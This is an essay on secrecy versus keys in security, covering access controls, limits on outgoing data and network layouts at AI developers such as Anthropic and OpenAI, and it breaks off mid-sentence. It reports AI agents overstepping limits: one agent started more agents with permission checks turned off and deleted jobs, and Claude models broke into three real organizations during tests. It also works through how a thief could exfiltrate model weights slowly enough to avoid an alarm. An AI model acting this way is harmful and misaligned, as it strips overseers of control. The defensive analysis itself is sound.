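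The secrecy of a floor plan is also hard to measure in bits, because a roughly correct guess is useful, while a password guess with one wrong character fails. A burglar who expects the server room to be in the basement, near the power supply, may be right often enough.

An employee remembers different kinds of secrets. When an administrator leaves, the company can change the passwords the administrator knew, which makes the old ones worthless. But the administrator also knows which colleagues are careless, how the backup system works and which alarms the night staff ignore. To make that knowledge worthless, the company would have to change the colleagues, the backup system and the night staff's habits.

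The security consultant Fred Cohen used this kind of knowledge to defend obscurity in the RISKS Digest. He asked how many readers would give him everything their staff knew about their organization, tell him to do harm, and expect him to do no better than he would without the information. Surely few would, but what the staff know includes their passwords, so the challenge does not separate keys from other secrets. In a fairer version, readers would give Cohen everything except the keys. He would probably still do better than an uninformed attacker, and the size of his advantage would show how much the organization relies on keeping its system secret.

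### Why organizations blur the line

Some facts have only some of the five properties. Felten's example of a secret that cannot be a key is the route of a troopship, because a ship cannot be encrypted and transmitted across the ocean. He therefore counted the route as the algorithm, which the navy has no choice but to keep secret. Judged by the five properties, however, the route is partly like a key. It is easy to replace, since the navy can choose a new one for each voyage, and the damage from its loss is local, since an enemy who learns one route endangers one ship. It falls short because anyone who sights the ship learns part of the route, and because coasts, fuel and weather limit the choice. A guard's schedule drawn at random each night is similar.

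*Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) draws the same kind of distinction for land mines. Their exact positions are part of the key, while the method of choosing them is less secret, though hiding it might still help. Schneier argues that an algorithm that has to stay secret is part of the key and that its owner should protect it as such. This advice is hard to follow for a floor plan, because treating the plan as a key would mean being ready to replace it.

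A company can sometimes add a property that a secret lacks. It can replace a shared door code with individual ones, or a predictable server name with a long random string. The random name is hard to guess, but it will appear in logs, bookmarks and messages between colleagues, so ordinary use may soon reveal it.

Small facts also combine, and if they are independent, their bits add up. Identifying one person in the United States takes about 28 bits. Sex provides 1 bit, date of birth about 15 and postal code about 15, for a total of about 31. This fits an older finding by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that these three facts uniquely identify 87% of Americans, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). In a company of 2,000 people, an attacker needs only about 11 bits to identify a particular employee. A fact that fits a quarter of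 the staff provides 2 bits, so six such facts would usually be enough.

Until recently, assembling such facts took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 (67%) of them, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to find than most because they had all publicly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested a common defense on synthetic interviews based on real people. They masked the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects AI models could identify, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them.

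The forum users had relied on the effort needed to connect what they had written, and they became exposed when that came to take little effort, even though they had not lost any secret. A company relies on the same protection when it judges each detail about its staff and offices separately and finds each one harmless. Unlike with a key, it cannot calculate how long this protection will last.

Finally, the same person often knows both the key and the system. Kerckhoffs imagined an enemy who captures the army's tables and machines while the officer keeps the key in his head. In a company, much of the system is in people's heads too. An engineer who maintains the servers holding an AI developer's model weights has a password, and also knows who approves transfers and what the monitoring tends to miss. An attacker who recruits the engineer gets all of it. Schneier described the opposite arrangement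 in airline security, where separate groups know about the cockpit door, the screening rules and the way onto the tarmac. No single person can give everything away, but there are dozens of secrets, and he thought that exposing any one of them could break the system. A cipher's designer can put everything that must stay secret into one key, but Schneier saw no way to do this for an airline.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

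Priestley argued that there may be no real boundary between obscurity and security. Suppose someone hides bank account passwords in a few unused bytes of a hard drive and remembers only where they are. If the drive has 2ⁿ possible locations, an attacker may have to search all of them. Breaking an *n*-bit cipher by trying every key also takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. If the only difference is that *n* is larger for the cipher, Priestley wrote, then the problem is that the hard drive is too small. A newsgroup member quoted on the security site defuse.ca made a similar objection, that a key is just a needle in an enormous haystack.

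The site's author replied that real security takes a measurable amount of work to break. A lottery winner could put the money in a safe rated to withstand an hour of attack with blowtorches, or hide it inside a car door. The car door protects the money until a thief thinks of looking there, and nobody can say when that will be. By this definition, even a one-bit key counts as real security, though very weak, because everyone knows that it takes at most two guesses.

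Priestley's hard drive also shows that a key is much easier to strengthen than a hiding place. A one-terabyte drive has about 2⁴⁰ positions, and a computer that reads 200 megabytes a second can search them all in 83 minutes. Doubling the number of positions requires a drive twice as large, while doubling the number of possible keys requires storing only one more bit. To match a 128-bit key, the owner would need about 3 × 10²⁶ such drives. The difference is one of degree, as Priestley said, but it is too large for any owner to close by adding storage.

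The objection doesn't affect the other four properties either. For example, replacing one secret may take five minutes, while replacing another that is equally hard to guess may require a new building. Priestley accepted much of this. He thought that good security "localizes obscurity" in passwords and private keys, where a failure has limited effects, and that hiding things elsewhere works for short periods or to make intruders reveal themselves.

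In a mailing-list message, Bellovin (2009) passed on a friend's comparison of insecurity to entropy, which people can move around but not destroy. Encryption moves the insecurity of a communications link to the key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometers of cable. An organization does the same when it relies on locks and credentials instead of a secret floor plan. This is worthwhile only if the organization protects those few keys well. Where no key can replace the secret, as with the troopship, the organization has to estimate how long the secret will last and what an attacker could do once it is out.

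## Access controls: public rules, secret credentials

Access controls resemble a cipher more than any other part of a company's defenses. Their designer can rely on secret credentials, such as passwords and hardware tokens, and assume that attackers know everything else. This works only if every way of getting access depends on a credential, including the procedure for people who have lost theirs.

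### One request, step by step

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. Suppose that an engineer at an AI developer wants to copy a file of model weights to another machine. The request goes through four steps:

1. The engineer presents a credential. The login service checks it to authenticate the engineer, which means confirming who is asking.
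2. The storage system looks up a rule, such as a list of the people who may copy the file, to see whether the company has authorized this engineer.
3. The mechanism that controls the file enforces the rule by starting the copy or refusing it.
4. A log records the request, the time and the outcome.

A program that needs a file goes through the same steps, though its credential is usually a long random string or a cryptographic key stored on a server.

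| Step | What an attacker may know | What an attacker must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Which kind the company uses | The credential itself, or the key that signs login passes |
| Rule | Its general terms, such as "two people must approve" | The power to change it |
| Enforcement | The software and how it works | A way around it |
| Log | That it records every request | The power to erase entries |

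Only the first row contains a secret. In the others, the company has to stop attackers from changing things, not from reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder showed how hard this can be by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. A company can publish its rules as long as it knows who is at the end of that chain.

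The login service needs a record to check credentials against, and that record could itself be worth stealing. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with the idea of storing each password only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored form. The scrambling method can be public, provided that the passwords are hard to guess.

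The signing key in the first row needs more protection than any one employee's password. After an engineer logs in, the service usually issues a temporary digital pass, signed with this secret key, so that the engineer does not have to log in again for every file. Other systems accept any pass with a valid signature. The key is hard to guess, but a thief who obtains it can issue passes in anyone's name, whereas a stolen password can be used to impersonate only its owner.

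Thieves can also steal the pass. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits this risk by requiring a new login every hour for its most powerful cloud accounts, according to its February 2026 risk report. A pass stolen at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes left. A thief who knows about the hourly limit still has to work within it.

### Hardware tokens

Employees can reveal a password by typing it into a forged login page. A hardware token, a small device containing a private key, prevents this by never disclosing the key. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random number, and the token signs it together with the page's address, which the browser supplies. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. An eavesdropper cannot reuse the signature because the next login will involve a different number. A forged page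 can pass along the real site's number, but the token will then sign the forged page's address, and the real site will reject the signature.

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that users also need to verify that they have reached the right computer. People do this badly. Paganini (2026), in *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA*, described callers who posed as a company's technical staff and sent executives to a login page whose address began with the company's name but ended in a domain the attackers had chosen. An executive might read only the beginning of the address, but a token tied to the company's real domain would not produce a usable signature on that page. Knowing how the token works would not help the attackers unless the company also accepted a weaker login method.

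### Approval by a second person

A company may require more than one person's credential for its most sensitive files. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, among the safeguards the company introduced for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that time. The permission then expires automatically.

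An attacker who reads this description learns that taking over one account is probably not enough. A list of the people who can request and approve access would be much more useful. Such a list would be especially sensitive because it would name people whom Anthropic's safeguards are not meant to stop. Anthropic calls them "sophisticated insiders" and defines them as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time.

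A company can make a leaked list of approvers less useful by choosing the approver for each request at random. Suppose a thief knows the names of all 20 approvers and has corrupted one of them, along with one engineer. If the engineer can choose the approver, the theft succeeds every time. If a computer chooses at random, the request has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the accomplice and otherwise goes to an honest approver, who may ask questions.

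An honest approver can still make a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether they need access. That judgment depends on the approver's information, and an attacker who has taken over an engineer's account and knows which project is about to start a test can write a convincing reason for access. The approver can defend against this by calling the engineer, but a busy approver may not.

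### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI gave an unusually specific account of its access controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It named its login service, Microsoft's Azure Entra ID, and Kubernetes, the software that manages its research computing. An internal service called AccessManager sent access requests to the approvers set by company policy. Access to storage containing model weights required more than one approval and expired after a set period. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions, so that employees would not rely on broad ones. OpenAI did not name the approvers or say how long access lasted, and wrote that it was intentionally withholding the details of how it detects intruders.

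Naming a product helps attackers a little, since they can study it and wait for someone to find a flaw. But many companies use Entra ID, and an attacker could probably have learned of OpenAI's choice from a job advertisement or a former employee. The disclosure also had benefits. OpenAI said it hoped to help other laboratories and security professionals, and it was recruiting.

OpenAI's newer documents are less specific. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor authentication (which requires more than one proof of identity), approval by several people and detailed logging, but does not say which products provide them. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with disclosure laws, so it may be less detailed because it serves a different purpose, not because OpenAI decided to become more secretive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*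 (2026), OpenAI reported that it had isolated risky research programs more strictly and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds all the time. Like Kerckhoffs, OpenAI planned for an enemy defeating one part of the system, and it designed the new network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

Anthropic also describes the types of control it uses but withholds many details. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including hardware tokens, approved devices and hourly logins. Anthropic blacked out part of a footnote to the entry on two-person approval "for public safety considerations". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the next report, says that it also listed ten controls and that Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of them without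 identifying which six.

A company has a lasting reason to restrict approvers' names, because they help an attacker even if the control works perfectly. A caveat may describe a weakness, like those in the classified volume on Baran's network, and the reason for withholding it ends once engineers have fixed the weakness. Readers of a redacted report cannot tell which kind of information was removed.

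The redactions may also hide less than they seem to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, has a redacted public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. But Anthropic gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board, and the trust that helps oversee the company, and any one of these people could pass it to a spy. Anthropic would therefore be wise to assume that its most capable attackers have the full text, even if the redactions keep it from others.

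### A limit on outgoing data

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold its weights. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the limit is *r* bytes a second, copying them out takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. For one terabyte of weights and a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, this is

10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

An attacker who learns the limit can calculate the same figure but cannot send data any faster. Like a strong cipher, the limit is still effective when attackers know how it works, although it contains no secret. It protects model weights because they are very large. It would do little to protect a password or a one-page description of a new training method, which an attacker could send in less than a second.

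The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, independently of other days. The thief's chance of going unnoticed for 116 days is 0.95¹¹⁶, or about 0.3%. A thief who knows the limit might improve those odds by sending data slowly enough to avoid an alarm, but the theft would then take even longer.

Attackers can also shorten the time they need. Storing each weight with half as many bits cuts it to 58 days, usually with some loss of quality. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines needs less than 12 days. The company therefore has to limit the total flow from all its machines, and it needs other defenses against someone who carries out a disk.

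Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" in 2025 and did not publish a rate. It expected eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also reported that imposing the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn what data was leaving and why. OpenAI's 2024 account described a different restriction, in which the network blocked its research computers from sending data anywhere except to destinations on an approved list. A company can use both, because the list controls where data goes and a rate limit controls how much can leave.

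### Exceptions and misconfigured rules

Both kinds of restriction fail if there is a way around them. Suppose a research team needs to send large files to a partner, and the company exempts one connection from the limit, allowing it to carry 100 megabytes a second. A thief who finds this connection can remove the terabyte of weights in less than three hours. Finding the exception saves the thief almost 116 days, while knowing the general limit was of little use.

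OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research sometimes required exceptions, with other controls to compensate for them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses". Neither company published a list of its exceptions, with good reason, because an exception often has no credential of its own and its safety may depend on attackers not knowing about it. A company that wants its access controls to withstand disclosure should therefore give every exception a credential, an owner and an expiry date, or remove it.

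Old exceptions can cause harm even without an attacker. The commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Instructions left over from earlier work led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company learned of them only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

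An exception can also disable the log. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside workers who rated Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had this access. According to the commentary, the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

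Sometimes a written rule is sound but the computer does not apply it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were being tested without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake in another organization's test environment let them reach the internet. Someone who reviewed only the design of such a test could have missed the mistake.

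Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default makes mistakes like this easier to find. If a company leaves an engineer off a list of permitted users, the engineer will soon complain. If it leaves someone off a list of forbidden users, that person gets in and nobody may notice. OpenAI's list of approved destinations also refuses access by default, but such a default protects only the machines where someone has turned it on.

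A flaw in one system can also expose a credential for another. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string that lets a program use an AI model. According to the commentary, the key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public and which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors did not get any model weights.

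### The caller who knows the procedure

Employees lose tokens and forget passwords, so every company needs a way to let them back in. If the help desk restores an account for anyone who sounds convincing and knows a few facts, an attacker who learns the procedure and those facts can get in without the employee's credential.

This happened to the Co-op, a British retailer, in April 2025. Its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, testified that July before the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). MTI's *M&S vs Co-op* quotes him as saying that the attackers impersonated a colleague and correctly answered several security questions to get the account reset. Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) reports that they began malicious activity about an hour after gaining access. A summary of the hearing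 by Beyond the Vote says that the Co-op detected the attack quickly and restricted the account, which prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The attackers still took data on every member, according to TechRadar's *Data of all 6.5 million Co-op members stolen*.

The security questions served as credentials, but their answers were hard to keep secret and hard to replace. Suppose a help desk asks for an employee's month of birth, office and manager. With 12 months, 5 offices and 20 managers, there are 1,200 combinations, or about 10 bits. That might be enough against a caller who has to guess and gets only three tries. But colleagues know these facts, social media may reveal them, and the employee cannot change a month of birth after a leak. In *Anatomy of an Attack*, the security research team Unit 42 described an attacker who got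 past such checks at several help desks and noted that social platforms supply much of the necessary information.

Stronger credentials do not solve this problem if the help desk can replace them. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes callers who obtained a password reset and then registered their own device as the employee's second proof of identity. The attacker never has to defeat the employee's hardware token, because the company now accepts the attacker's device instead.

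Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, explicitly including access during recovery and maintenance. Their question about O'Hara leads to the same conclusion. A help-desk worker who can reset an engineer's account can in effect reach everything the engineer can. If copying the model weights takes a hardware token and two people's approval, but one worker can replace the token after a phone call, the company has less protection than its written rule suggests. An attacker who makes two such calls might be able to impersonate both the engineer and the approver.

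A company can make recovery depend on a key too. It can give each engineer a spare token to keep in a safe, or require the engineer to appear in person and have a second staff member approve the reset. An attacker could then read the help desk's instructions without learning how to pass the check. However, an engineer who loses a token while traveling may be unable to work for a day or more. The rule would be very disruptive for thousands of ordinary accounts, but acceptable for the few that can access the weights.

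## Network layouts: how long they stay hidden and what relies on it

A network layout shows which machines exist, their names, where they are and which can reach which. An attacker who has stolen an engineer's credentials still has to find a machine that accepts them. If a company's access controls are sound, knowing the complete layout should not be enough to get an attacker into any machine. In practice, some machines have weak access controls or none, and the company relies on nobody finding them.

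### What a layout tells an attacker

A network map helps an attacker choose a target and a route. For example, if the servers that store an AI developer's model weights accept connections from only a few research machines, the attacker needs to know which machines those are and which easier targets can reach them.

Attackers learn a network's layout through reconnaissance. From outside, they can collect web addresses, job advertisements that mention products, and the customer lists that software suppliers publish. They can learn more from any employee's computer, because it stores the addresses of the servers its user needs.

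An invented example shows what a map is worth. Suppose that a developer has 5,000 machines and that three of them store the weights. An intruder who examines machines in random order will look at an average of

(5,000 + 1) / (3 + 1) ≈ 1,250

machines before finding one of the three. If each examination has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, a search of that length sets one off with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%. An intruder who has a map and needs to pass through only four machines runs a risk of 0.4%.

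However, few intruders search at random. If a staff directory or a naming scheme narrows the candidates to 50 machines, the average search falls to about 13 machines and the risk of setting off an alarm falls to 1.3%. The company then loses most of the benefit of hiding its layout, even though nobody has stolen the network map.

### Swire's model of repeated attacks

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy while computer specialists distrust it. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, imagined a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. A trespasser who has never seen the pit may fall in, but one who jumps clear will walk around it next time. Even one who falls in may radio a warning to friends, who can post the pit's position on the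 internet.

How much hiding something helps depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn each time, and whether they tell others. Swire combined these factors into one, the extent to which an attack is a first attack. An attacker who has read online about a hidden pit is not making a first attack, even on a first visit.

The owner can try to keep attackers from using what they learned in earlier attacks by digging more pits, or by filling some in and digging others at random. Swire thought cryptographic keys work the same way. An attacker who finds Bob's key has learned nothing about Alice's and has to start again.

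An attack on a computer usually follows many earlier ones, because attackers lose little by trying. An army that storms a city wall loses soldiers, but a hacker anywhere in the world can send thousands of probes to a firewall, the filter between a company's network and the internet. Swire reported that the US military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month.

In another of his examples, a program has twelve routes to a forbidden function, and its designer has set traps on eleven of them that permanently freeze the program. An attacker with only one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of finding the open route. An attacker with many copies can try the routes in turn and will find it after 6.5 attempts on average. If the designer could reshuffle the traps after every attempt, attackers would learn nothing from their failures, but they would still get through after 12 attempts on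 average, which is less than twice as many. To add much more work, the designer needs far more routes, as with a long key, or a way to make each failure set attackers back much further.

Hiding a fact can also hurt the defense, because people who could help fix a weakness do not learn of it. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, therefore weighed how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The table lists his names for the four combinations, with an example of each from a company's defenses.

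| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the code of a widely used login program | Public domain: the address of the head office |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a new flaw in a product that many companies use | Military: the address of one company's unrepaired server |

Swire placed military secrets where he did because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to make repairs. A company is in the same position with its own network, because it can tell its administrators about a faulty server without telling anyone else.

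The model's factors are rated only as high or low, and one of them, how much attackers learn from each attack, is particularly hard to judge. Shostack warned in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders will make bad decisions if they underestimate this, for example by assuming that something will take attackers weeks to figure out. In reply, Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate.

### Aitel's objection

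Swire posted the 2004 article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws, and asked for comments. The next morning, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called the article "academic fluff". In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) argued that analogies between the physical world and information do not work at all. People notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer.

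Swire (2004), in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, granted that people can copy information but not chairs, and asked whether that changes everything about security. He thought computer and physical security differ because computer attackers usually attack more often, learn more and share more, though some physical attackers do the same. In a later message, *Security & Obscurity: physical-world analogies* (2004), he compared a firewall to the guards at a gate, who also screen outsiders more strictly when the threat rises. He added that managers have to decide every day what to keep secret, but few have time to become experts, so they need an approximate rule that covers both fields.

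Aitel also attacked the example of the program with traps, arguing that an attacker can run one copy as often as necessary and so never needs a second. Swire welcomed this as support for his theory, since Aitel's argument depended on the number of attacks. He added that attackers sometimes cannot keep trying, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel replied that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". He said that researchers attack a program by analyzing it for flaws on their own machines, where they can restore it to an earlier state after any failure, and that this differs from attacking a live machine on a network. Aitel also complained that Swire had never defined when secrecy is "effective" and that nobody could test his claims.

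Aitel was right about the two meanings, and his distinction makes Swire's model more useful for networks. An attacker can buy the same firewall a company uses, spend months finding a flaw in it at home, and then attack the company once, in what looks to the company like a first attack. But practicing at home doesn't show the attacker how the company has connected the firewall to the rest of its systems. The attacker still has to learn that on the live network.

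An intruder can copy a network diagram and leave the original in place, so a company may believe its layout is secret long after it has leaked. Swire's three factors still describe when hiding works, but a defender often cannot observe them.

### A network with only one copy

Nobody can buy a copy of an AI developer's network to practice on. Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the list, made a related point in a letter that Swire answered. He wrote that advocates of open software who call for disclosure mean programs that people distribute. A corporate network, he argued, is specialized infrastructure, and its owner has no duty to reveal it.

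Swire's example of a defense that faces true first attacks was a power grid or an air defense system with several linked control centers. Attackers cannot rehearse a full assault, so they may not learn which centers they must disable, and in what order, until they try. A developer's internal network is somewhat similar, because the routes between its machines exist nowhere else.

Parts of any company's network become known through its commercial products and its staff. An intruder who stays for months can learn as much as dozens of brief attackers, and a spy agency can pass the resulting map to every team that works for it. Swire advised anyone facing a determined and resourceful enemy to assume that the enemy will discover any known flaw in the defense. AI developers expect to face such enemies. A hidden layout will probably slow down a stranger, but a developer should not rely on it against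 a state that may have broken into the network before.

### Automated reconnaissance

Secrecy also stops attackers who do not understand what they are doing. Swire described novices who followed a script written by someone more skilled. If a step did not work on a particular target, they could not tell why, and the attack failed. An unusual layout would have stopped many of them.

AI removes much of the protection that a hidden network layout provides, because an AI agent can work out why a step in an attack failed. The security executive David Lindner thinks AI helps less experienced attackers by adapting published accounts of past attacks to the situation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). AI also doesn't tire, so it can keep trying when a person might give up.

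Attackers already use AI in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The tool carried out reconnaissance, tested credentials and extracted data while the hackers supervised at a high level, according to PCQuest's *The first AI powered cyberattack*.

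Further evidence comes from security tests that were supposed to stay inside artificial environments. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* explains that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and discovered that its Claude models had broken into three organizations without authorization, the first in April 2026. These figures can't be used as a success rate because the models' intended targets were in the test environment. According to Jason Hiner's newsletter The Deep View, the models got in through weak passwords and exposed endpoints (points where outsiders can connect to a system), and the organizations did not detect them.

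McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, concludes that basic security measures still decide the outcome. Sophos sells such measures, but these cases support his conclusion. A weak password gives poor protection whether or not the network layout is secret. An exposed endpoint without proper access control is safe only until someone finds it, and AI agents can check a great many endpoints.

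Even closely guarded networks contain flaws that AI can find. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test with intelligence agencies (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Because the agencies took part, the test does not show that an outsider could have broken in. But the agencies still needed to find and repair those flaws, even though the systems were secret.

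Automation matters partly because it makes attacks cheap enough to repeat. If each attack has a probability *p* of revealing the layout to people who will share it, the chance that the layout is still secret after *n* attacks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of revealing the layout (*p* = 1%), the chance that it is still secret is 90% after 10 attacks, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. A layout could therefore stay secret for years while only a few skilled teams have time to study it, then become known soon after anyone can launch a thousand attacks.

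Defenders can run the same agents. A company can estimate how quickly attackers would learn its network layout by giving the agents an ordinary employee's access and measuring how long they take to find its most sensitive machines. It would have to repeat the test whenever better models appear.

### Networks that ignore location

Many corporate networks make their layout more important than it needs to be. A firewall keeps outsiders out, and the machines behind it accept connections from one another because they are on the same network. An intruder who gets past the firewall can reach many of them without another check, which makes a map of the network very useful.

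Google replaced this arrangement with one that its engineers Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in their 2014 article *BeyondCorp*. Access depends on the user and the device, and an employee in a Google office gets no more trust than one in a coffee shop. When an engineer opens an internal tool for reviewing code, the request goes through these steps:

1. The request reaches a proxy, a gateway that stands in front of Google's internal applications and faces the open internet.
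2. The laptop proves with a digital certificate that it belongs to Google's inventory of managed devices.
3. The engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity.
4. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the right group and that both the engineer and the laptop are trusted enough for this tool.
5. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request on. It repeats the authorization check for each later request.

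Ward and Beyer explained that Google lists its internal applications in public DNS so that employees can find them from anywhere. Attackers can read these listings too, but this does little harm because knowing an application's name does not get anyone through the proxy. The secrets that do, such as the certificate's private key, are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense.

This openness lets anyone attack Google's proxy as many times as they like, so its software has to withstand attackers who study it for years. A thief who controls both an engineer's account and an approved laptop may also pass every check. A company can protect its most valuable files with both approaches, checking every request and allowing connections from only a few machines. An attacker who learns which machines are allowed still needs the credentials.

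### Template and instance

Ward and Beyer published a template that other companies could use to build their own networks, but not the instance, which is the particular network with its device inventory, software versions and unrepaired flaws. By separating the two, a company can disclose how its defense works while withholding facts that would mainly help an attacker.

The US National Security Agency publishes designs for networks that carry classified data, which government bodies can build from commercial products through a program called Commercial Solutions for Classified. The design for remote laptops, for example, wraps the data in two layers of encryption. The builder chooses approved products for the two layers that are independent of each other, usually from different manufacturers, so that one flaw is unlikely to break both. The builder then registers the finished system with the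 agency.

| Template | Instance |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers of encryption | Which two products, and which versions |
| A proxy checks every request | The updates that the proxy still needs |
| Few machines can reach the model weights | The names and addresses of those machines |
| Data may go only to approved destinations | The current exceptions |

A spy who reads the agency's template learns that breaking one layer is not enough, while one who knows the instance can buy the two products and search them for flaws. The agency's practice is good evidence that a strong network design can stay secure after publication, even when the data are secret and the enemies are states. It is weaker evidence that a single company should publish its template, because the agency has to show its designs to many government bodies and suppliers, and a company with one network does not.

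Facts about the instance also become more dangerous with time. A firewall's version number may be harmless until someone announces a flaw in that version, when attackers can use the number to find a way in. Hiner cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers go after 88% of known flaws within two days. A company that takes a week to install fixes would be relying on attackers not knowing which version it uses.

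Research on software flaws also supports withholding such details. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that their finders had disclosed fully with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. After full disclosure, attacks were more likely to begin, spread faster and reached more targets. Many organizations could be using the flawed software, so far more attackers had a reason to act on the news than would want one company's network map. But disclosure also lets the users of a common product protect themselves, whereas hardly anyone outside a company could use its list of overdue repairs for defense.

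A company can find out what relies on the secrecy of its network layout by asking what it would have to change tomorrow if its full network diagram leaked today. If the answer is a server with no password, the company should add one now. If the answer is a machine that nobody can repair until next month, secrecy is a reasonable stopgap until then.

### The guessed address of Claude Mythos Preview

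Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but intended to give access only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using it on the day of the announcement.

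A group of unauthorized users reportedly guessed the web address of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that information about Anthropic's past practices had leaked earlier, after hackers obtained it from Mercor, an AI training startup. One member of the group also worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job.

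Anthropic had announced the model only that day, but in Swire's terms this was not a first attack. The naming pattern was already visible from earlier models, and another group had already stolen and shared information. The new model's address followed the same pattern. A random address would have been much harder to guess, though the attacking group's member at the contractor might still have come across it at work.

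The group needed more than the address to get in. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described what appears to be the same incident as involving the contractors' stolen API key. If that key had worked only for the models the contractors needed, the group would have been refused access even after guessing the address correctly. Anthropic said in April that it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

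The address would probably not have stayed secret for long. Lindner thought a leak was almost inevitable, estimating that thousands of people at the approved companies had access to Mythos. Each of them could have told others where the model was, just as each of the many holders of Kerckhoffs's code dictionaries could have lost a copy.

### Cathedral's route through business software

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. Cathedral ran the test under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents exploited weaknesses in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job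 offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

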